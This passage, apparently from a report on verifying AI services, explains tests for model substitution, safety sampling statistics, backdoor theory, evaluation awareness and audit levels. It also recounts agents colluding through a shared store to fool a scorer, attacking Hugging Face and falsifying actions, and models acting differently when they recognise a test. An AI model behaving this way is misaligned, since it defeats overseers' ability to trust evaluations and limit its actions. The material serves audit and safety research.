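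The rank-based test works only for models with published weights, since the verifier needs the reference copy's ranking of every token. If a service returns log-probabilities, a verifier with the weights can compare those directly. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that uses software alone, but log-probabilities vary somewhat between chips and between versions of the serving software. In March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. The comparison could be even more precise if the provider agreed to disclose the random seed behind each answer.

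### Fingerprinting

Fingerprinting identifies which of many known models a service most resembles, whereas the two tests above check for a match with one particular model. The verifier sends a few carefully chosen questions to every model on a list, converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, and stores it. The verifier then sends the same questions to the service and finds the model whose numbers are closest to the service's. LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, distinguishes 42 versions of language models with eight questions.

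A fingerprint can suggest which model is being served, which a two-sample test can't. However, the closest match among the candidate models may be wrong, particularly if the true model isn't among them. Fingerprints also tend to survive small changes to a model, which helps a developer find stolen copies but makes it harder for a customer to tell whether the provider has altered the model.

Testers can design the questions for one target model. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate pictures. Such a model converts a prompt into a list of numbers before drawing. If testers gradually shift these numbers from those for "corgi" to those for "bagel", the model draws only dogs, then an unpredictable mixture, then only bagels. The unpredictable zone differs between models. For Stable Diffusion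 2.1 it ran from 35% to 65% of the way, and for Dreamlike Photoreal from 60% to 75%.

Zhao and colleagues search for a prompt whose numbers fall inside the target model's zone. A customer sends this prompt ten times and counts how many pictures show the original subject. A roughly even split suggests that the service is running the claimed model, while ten pictures of the same thing suggest a different one. Finding the prompt requires access to the model's internals, so the developer of a closed model has to produce it, but the company being checked doesn't have to help.

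### The 2026 audit of resold models

*Real Money, Fake Models*, the CISPA research centre's audit of unofficial resellers, combined fingerprinting with other checks. The researchers traced web addresses in published research code and found 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. For detailed testing, they chose three that were popular and accessible and offered all the models of interest. They compared eight models from each, 24 endpoints in total, with the developers' official services in late 2025.

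Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check because their answers most resembled a different model. Another three matched the claimed model but were unusually far from it. To test how reliable these results were, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving known substitutes. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the claimed model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. For model equality testing, these rates were 4.7% and 18.7%.

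These error rates make it very unlikely that all eleven failures were mistakes. Two were GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B, a swap that would save a reseller a lot of money. But in four others, the nearest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Cost-cutting seems less likely to explain those four, and some of them may be confusions between similar models.

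An endpoint can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official service. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's official service, but about 37% through the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints had the fingerprint of Gemini-2.5-flash. The researchers conjecture that the resellers served the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its hidden reasoning to save money.

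A substitute can also match the advertised model on one test and score far below it on another. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tested the genuine versions of both, they scored within two percentage points of each other on a set of difficult science questions, but on competition mathematics GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen 3.3%.

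The resold models gave more harmful answers than the official ones in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised by various jailbreaks and rated the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Under a jailbreak that reverses the characters of a request, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67, so anyone who measured Gemini's safety through these resellers would have thought it safer than it was. Under another jailbreak, the official GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 and one reseller's version scored 0.04, which is double but still very low.

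The detailed results cover three resellers chosen partly for popularity, so they don't show how common cheating is among the other 14, let alone among hosts in general. More expensive endpoints didn't perform closer to the official service.

### Comparing tool choices

An agent sometimes returns only an action, such as a request to create a calendar entry, and no text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions instead. When several tools do the same job, a model tends to choose some more often than others, and these tendencies differ between models because of how their developers trained them.

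Their test puts the model in 20 situations, each with several equivalent tools, such as three email services for sending the same message. The verifier repeats each situation 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools and keeping their descriptions equally long so that neither order nor length influences the choice. The verifier records how often the model picks each tool, calls no tool, or produces a malformed call. Suppose the reference copy picks the three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the service picks them 40%, 40% and 20%. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so this situation adds 0.06 to the total, before scaling by a constant. The verifier adds up all 20 situations and sets the threshold by permutation, shuffling the labels within each situation.

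A full tool-choice test takes 1,000 queries and typically costs less than a dollar. Wang and colleagues tried it on 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and never reported a difference when it compared a model with itself. Model equality testing did equally well on these models. The tool-choice test also distinguished nine closed OpenAI models from one another, and when the researchers bought access to the same nine through OpenRouter, all of them matched OpenAI's official service.

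### What a mismatch does not prove

Comparing tool choices has an advantage when a host adds a system prompt. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five small models without changing their weights. The prompt was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. They tested each model against itself without the prompt, so any detection of model substitution was a false positive.

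| Test | Single space | Short sentence | Longer instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| LLMmap, adapted as a two-sample test | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

These percentages are rough. With one false alarm in 15, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 32%, and all five models have fewer than two billion parameters. But the difference between 1 and 10 is large enough to take seriously. The problem is also common. Wang and colleagues counted tokens at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, in some cases because the host had inserted a hidden system prompt.

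The researchers also ran three of the tests on nine endpoints whose true configuration they didn't know. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and model equality testing accepted one. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, a sign of hidden text, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. This fits the explanation that the other tests rejected endpoints because of hidden prompts, but nobody outside the hosts can confirm it.

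Whether such an alarm is false depends on the claim. If a host promises only to run a certain model, a hidden system prompt doesn't break the promise. The hospital's claim covers the whole configuration, so an unlisted system prompt is a breach, and AgentProv's insensitivity to it is a drawback. Running both kinds of test makes sense. If only the text differs, the hospital should first ask the operator about prompts and settings. If the tool choices differ too, substitution becomes more likely, though a long enough system prompt can also change tool choices.

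In Moonshot AI's comparison of the companies that host its Kimi models, misused decoding parameters explained a significant portion of the earlier complaints. This supports checking the settings first, since accusing a host of fraud after the first mismatch would often have been wrong. A developer can find such causes more easily than a customer because it knows how its model should be run and can ask the host to correct a setting, then test again.

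### Closed models, small changes and recognised tests

All of these methods need a trustworthy reference to compare the service with. For a closed model, the developer's official service can be that reference only when the verifier is checking a reseller. A customer who buys directly from the developer can save the service's answers and compare them with later ones, which may reveal a change but can't show that the original service was as promised. The hospital's reference copy must also include the operator's system prompt, document search and tools, or it will differ from the service even if the operator is honest. The hospital therefore has to obtain those parts, or a separate trusted installation of the agent, when it negotiates the contract.

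A provider may also treat test traffic differently from ordinary traffic. Public exam questions are the easiest to recognise. A verifier can reduce this risk by writing new questions, keeping them private and mixing them with its normal requests. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The small model passed the test in those situations but failed in 12 new ones. New questions protect better against this kind of imitation than against a provider that can identify the verifier from its account or pattern of use.

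Partial substitution is even harder to detect. AgentProv stopped rejecting a service that mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini once GPT-4o handled half of the requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit versions of larger Llama models with answers from the original models. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing did no better than chance.

The hospital wanted a 95% chance of detecting an operator that uses another model for a tenth of its replies. The MMD shrinks with the square of the substituted share, so substituting a tenth of the answers produces an MMD a hundredth as large as substituting all of them. Random noise in the estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so the hospital needs roughly 100 times as many answers as it would to detect full substitution. If 250 are enough for full substitution, it needs about 25,000.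 Gao and colleagues paid $0.14 for a 250-answer test of their most expensive endpoint. At that rate, 25,000 answers would cost about $14, but the hospital would pay more because its replies would be longer and its agent more expensive.

The greater difficulty is that a test with 25,000 answers would also detect harmless differences between chips or versions of the serving software, so the hospital can't simply test whether the gap is zero. It should first run the reference copy on several kinds of machine, measure how much the results differ, and set the contract's tolerance $\epsilon$ just above that. A substitution with a smaller effect than this ordinary variation will then pass, however many questions the hospital asks.

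## Testing for unsafe behaviour and reading a clean result

If the hospital's identity tests find nothing wrong, so the contracted model is writing the replies, those replies may still be dangerous. The hospital also wants evidence that at most 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful. Comparing the service with a reference copy can't provide this evidence, because the reference copy would give the same bad advice.

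### Choosing the cases

To estimate how often harm occurs, the hospital needs cases that resemble real use. Before the agent goes live, the hospital can remove the names from old messages in its patient inbox and have the agent answer them.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. Then they compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after the newer model's release. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, were correct 54% of the time.

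The hospital still needs difficult cases, because they can expose failures that ordinary messages trigger too rarely to show up in a sample. It might write a message about parking that mentions chest pain in the last line, or one in which a stranger poses as a nurse to get a dose. It should report these results separately, because if it mixed a thousand such messages into the random sample, the combined failure rate wouldn't describe the agent's real traffic.

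A low success rate for attacks also means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

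### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the hospital's two clinicians each spend a minute on each of 30,000 replies, the grading takes 1,000 hours of their combined time. A language model could do it far more cheaply, but it would pass some unsafe replies and flag some safe ones. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), neither better prompts nor training on human judgments has eliminated such mistakes.

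Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful replies. The grader's sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity $c$ is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The share of all replies that it flags is then

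$$f = h s + (1-h)(1-c), \quad \text{so} \quad h = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and passes 99% of harmless ones, and the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. Among 30,000 replies it will flag about 303, of which about 300 are harmless. The uncorrected harm rate would be 1%, a hundred times too high. The formula recovers the right answer, but only if the hospital knows $s$ and $c$ exactly. In practice clinicians have to estimate them by grading a separate set of $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless replies, which adds uncertainty. For a sample of $n$ replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

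$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-h)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{h^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

The middle term makes the estimate imprecise when harm is rare. Even if the clinicians grade 10,000 harmless replies, the standard error is about 13 in 10,000, much larger than the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the hospital is trying to establish. The correction is much more useful for common failings, such as unclear replies.

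For rare harms, the hospital should use the grader as a filter and have clinicians read every reply it flags. They would have 303 replies to read, which would take about ten hours. The clinicians then remove the false alarms, so the hospital has to allow only for the harmful replies that the grader missed.

### No failures in $n$ trials

Suppose the clinicians find no harmful replies at all. If the true rate is $p$, each reply has a probability of $1-p$ of being harmless, and $n$ independent replies are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

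$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials. Even then, there could be almost 100 harmful replies a month, and lowering that limit to ten would take 300,000 clean trials.

If the grader catches only a share $s$ of harmful replies (its sensitivity), the limit rises to $3/(ns)$. With a sensitivity of 90% the hospital needs about 33,000 replies, and with 50% it needs 60,000. Measuring sensitivity requires harmful replies, and the agent rarely produces any, so clinicians will have to write most of them. Theirs may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes, so the hospital should assume a lower sensitivity than it measures.

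A rule that allows no failures can also reject good services. An agent that gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 is ten times safer than the contract requires, yet it has a 26% chance of producing at least one in a sample of 30,000. With a sample of 63,000, the hospital can allow two harmful replies and still claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. The same agent would then fail less than 3% of the time. The hospital has to choose the sample size beforehand, because if it extended a disappointing test until the service passed, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

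The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand conversations with ten replies each are weaker evidence than 30,000 replies picked separately, because one misunderstanding can affect every reply in a conversation. If 2% of messages are in Spanish, a sample of 30,000 replies contains about 600 replies to Spanish messages, so a clean result shows only that fewer than 1 in 200 replies to Spanish messages are harmful.

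### Traffic outside the sample

The $3/n$ limit applies only to the traffic the hospital sampled. If the hospital samples in June, it learns little about messages sent in flu season. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts during that time complicate the comparison.

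A clean result is much less reassuring when someone may be attacking the agent, because attackers don't pick messages at random. Suppose one message in ten million gets the agent to recommend a lethal dose. A random sample of 30,000 messages would almost certainly miss it, and the rate of harm in ordinary traffic would be very low, but anyone who discovered the message could send it every day.

Small error rates also add up when agents carry out long tasks. If an agent takes 50 steps to rearrange a patient's treatment schedule and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 1 task in 200 goes wrong. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an agent that misreads a date in step 3 will act on it in step 4. The hospital should therefore count whole tasks as trials, and 30,000 tasks cost far more to run than 30,000 replies. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at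 Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variation each time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model can also have dangerous inputs because someone planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal. People often take this result to cover more than it does.

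The theorems concern classifiers, models that give one of two verdicts, such as approving or refusing a loan. Write the verdicts as 1 and −1. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. For any input $x$, the key's holder can compute a slightly altered input $x'$ that gets the opposite verdict:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$:

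$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. The function $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$.

The first theorem applies to every classifier, but only to testers who can only send inputs and read verdicts. It assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse), which digital signatures also require. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats most of a loan application as a message and the last few digits as a possible signature, and it flips the verdict if the signature is valid. In the toy signature scheme with public key (33, 3), an application whose hash is 4 would flip the verdict only if it ended in 16. With real keys,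 there are far too many possible endings for anyone to try. Someone who reads the classifier's code may notice the check, but still can't find an input that triggers it.

The second theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies only to much simpler models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

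$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer picks the numbers $g_i$ at random and then fits the weights $w_i$ to the data. The dishonest trainer does the same, except that the $g_i$ contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of each cosine and so reverses the verdict. Anyone who could detect the pattern efficiently could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

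Anyone who sees an input altered to use this second kind of backdoor next to its original can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks on the same model. They prove that for some deeper networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help the tester. But this result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix and the remaining layers to meet a smoothness condition. The key also works differently, making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

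Neither of the 2022 theorems covers a modern language model whose weights the tester can read. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) come closer to covering this case in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that the developer scrambles the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong cryptographic technique. For language models, they also need a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

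This is consistent with the $3/n$ limit. Triggering inputs almost never occur in ordinary traffic, so an agent could have a backdoor and still meet the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000. But the hospital can't treat a clean test as evidence that there is no backdoor. Access to the model's internals would expose a crude one, such as a password written into the code, but the second theorem shows that for some networks even full access isn't enough to find a backdoor. An operator that hosts the agent has less need for this cryptography, since it can change the model after the test.

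A verifier can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the change that the key makes. More training on clean data may not help, because they also show how to build a network that such training leaves unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors using only the model's answers, but they require the correct answers to follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern, which nobody has shown to be true of medical advice.

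### Models that recognise a test

The hospital's test also assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the test and afterwards. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". As *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out, the model's behaviour only has to depend on cues such as exam-like wording, and the model needn't be aware in any philosophical sense.

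In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies beat its predecessors. The top score in a 2025 study by Needham and others, which used different transcripts, was 83%. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that this was below a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among models with public weights, larger ones are better at telling tests from real use.

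Models mention being tested less often when nobody asks them about it. In one of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about 9% of transcripts. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous one-step tasks with visible reasoning and 6% of longer ones, mostly from a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures may understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

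It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution, so the suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then took the dangerous action anyway. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites more direct evidence of an effect. When researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, covert misbehaviour could increase. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested made little difference to what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment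 assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI says such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

The effect probably varies a lot between models and tasks. It can also reverse, since a model might behave worse if it treats a simulation as having no consequences. The hospital can't correct for an effect of unknown size and direction, so it should try to remove anything that would let the agent recognise a test.

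### Unannounced tests, real traffic and narrower claims

Once the agent is live, the simplest solution is to grade replies it has already sent to patients, since those conversations weren't tests when they took place. This is a good reason for the hospital to base its harm rate on delivered replies, as its contract provides, and to treat pre-launch results as preliminary.

A healthcare provider testing an AI service can't wait for real attackers, so it has to send difficult cases itself. It can send them from ordinary-looking patient accounts, at times the operator doesn't know, in the style of its patients' messages. A nurse should know which accounts are fictitious, or an invented emergency could delay the response to a real one. The operator can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know the timing, but the model may still behave differently if a message seems artificial. *UK AISI Alignment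 Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute investigated this problem. They collected their colleagues' real sessions with a coding assistant to work out whether the task or its surroundings made a test recognisable.

Models are much less likely to classify test cases drawn from real traffic as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it identified nearly all of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate was similar for real conversations that the researchers had cut off and rerun to produce new replies. A hospital without suitable records could start from a public collection of chats, which gave less accurate but still informative forecasts for ChatGPT.

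The forecasts had some large errors. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but after release it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better where rates changed substantially. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

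An agent's environment includes its tools. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses in coding tasks. When the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a model that tried to pick out the real session did no better than chance. The hospital could similarly test the agent on a copy of its booking system filled with fictitious patients.

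The claim should state the remaining uncertainty. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score, and Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. The hospital might write: *Of the replies that the listed configuration sent to our patients in March, fewer than 1 in 10,000 were harmful in the judgment of two clinicians, with 95% confidence.* It would report the results for difficult messages and for whole booking tasks separately, with the number of attempts and how much time the testers had. Since the claim doesn't cover attackers, the hospital also has to limit what a successful attack could do, for example by denying the agent access to prescriptions.

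## Auditing from inside the provider

All the hospital's tests so far have examined replies. To check claims about how the operator uses patient data or reports accidents, the hospital needs evidence from the operator's logs, files and staff. To get this evidence, it needs an outside auditor to whom the operator gives access.

### What each kind of access adds

An auditor's access can range from an ordinary customer account to a permanent desk in the provider's office.

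| Access | What the auditor can do with it | A claim it makes checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Ask questions and grade the answers | At most 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful |
| Unfiltered versions and fine-tuning | Switch off the guardrail, or train the model further | The model refuses to recommend lethal doses even without the guardrail |
| Weights and activations | Hash the model, search it for dangerous inputs, study its internal computation | The files on the server are those of the contracted model |
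| Logs and training records | Reconstruct what the service did and what went into the model | No patient data went into training |
| Documents and staff interviews | Compare the written rules with what people do | Engineers test every new system prompt before releasing it |
| Permanent presence | Watch decisions and changes as they happen | The provider followed its rules all year |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are too weak for auditing an AI system. Queries miss rare failures and don't reveal which component prevented a harmful answer. If the hospital's agent declines to recommend a lethal dose, queries alone can't show whether the model refused or the guardrail blocked its answer. An auditor who can switch off the guardrail can test each separately.

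Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training, so an auditor can use it to learn whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that the safety training suppresses. The hospital needs this test less than a government worried about weapons does, because patients can't retrain the agent.

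An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely, and keep making them. Casper and colleagues report that this finds failures people would be very unlikely to guess, including some triggered by apparent gibberish. The auditor can also study the activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads. For example, to show that a model doesn't pander to users' politics, an auditor limited to queries can only collect answers in which it doesn't. An auditor who can see the activations can also train a classifier to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a collection of answers, but the classifier might have missed information stored in a form it couldn't read. Even full access to the weights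 may not expose a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some simple networks.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" to mean access to code, training data, documents and internal test results. An auditor who knows which tests a company has run can run different ones. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found previously unnoticed child-abuse material in them.

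However, reading documents can't replace querying the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any audit because they provide concrete evidence about the system itself. An auditor who only reads documents might approve a system that doesn't match them.

Providers worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors do. Some tests can also run in sealed hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other.

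### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and several of the other contributors work for organisations that assess models, so they may be more optimistic about audits than an outsider. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

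| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries with guardrails on or off, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems; staff who don't follow the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some model internals, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
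| AAL-3, high | Several years; all weights, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, logs that reveal tampering | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. If the hospital claims that a guardrail screens every reply, an auditor at AAL-1 accepts the operator's word that it does and tests how well the guardrail works. At AAL-2, the auditor also reads a sample of the logs and confirms that the tested configuration is the one serving patients. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

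At AAL-3 the auditor can examine any system, including ones the operator never mentioned, and stays long enough to notice changes. This would expose most concealment if the monitoring equipment works as intended. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes the operator may have forged its logs and looks for evidence that is very hard to fake, such as records signed by the hardware. Brundage and colleagues have international treaties in mind for this level.

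In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. A company might have a well-protected public product and an internal version with fewer restrictions. An auditor who sees only the product could truthfully report that it is safe, and readers might conclude that everything the company runs is safe.

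### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of its public products would probably not have covered them. OpenAI then invited in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

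*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether agents could break into programs through specified weaknesses. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. At least 7% of the transcripts the investigators read contained actions that agents had falsified, all apparently small experiments.

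Nobody could have learned this by querying OpenAI's public models. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it tends to leave out those that didn't. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators could then report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack had quickly joined in.

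They also checked whether any transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check wouldn't reveal activity missing from both.

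The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The terms of the investigation also limited its conclusions:

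- It covered seven agreed questions, such as which models took part and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had added one of the seven.
- The questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.
- The investigators couldn't query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
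- They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report.

The investigators took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

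A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could refuse the investigators access next time. This dependence on OpenAI is a real weakness, though the report contains a lot that embarrasses the company. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it tells readers very little about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

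The investigation doesn't match any single AAL. It was shorter than an AAL-1 audit, but the investigators saw the kind of raw internal records that auditors would normally see only at higher levels. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw, because the level alone could mislead readers.

### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first such evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan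 to stop AI from going rogue*.

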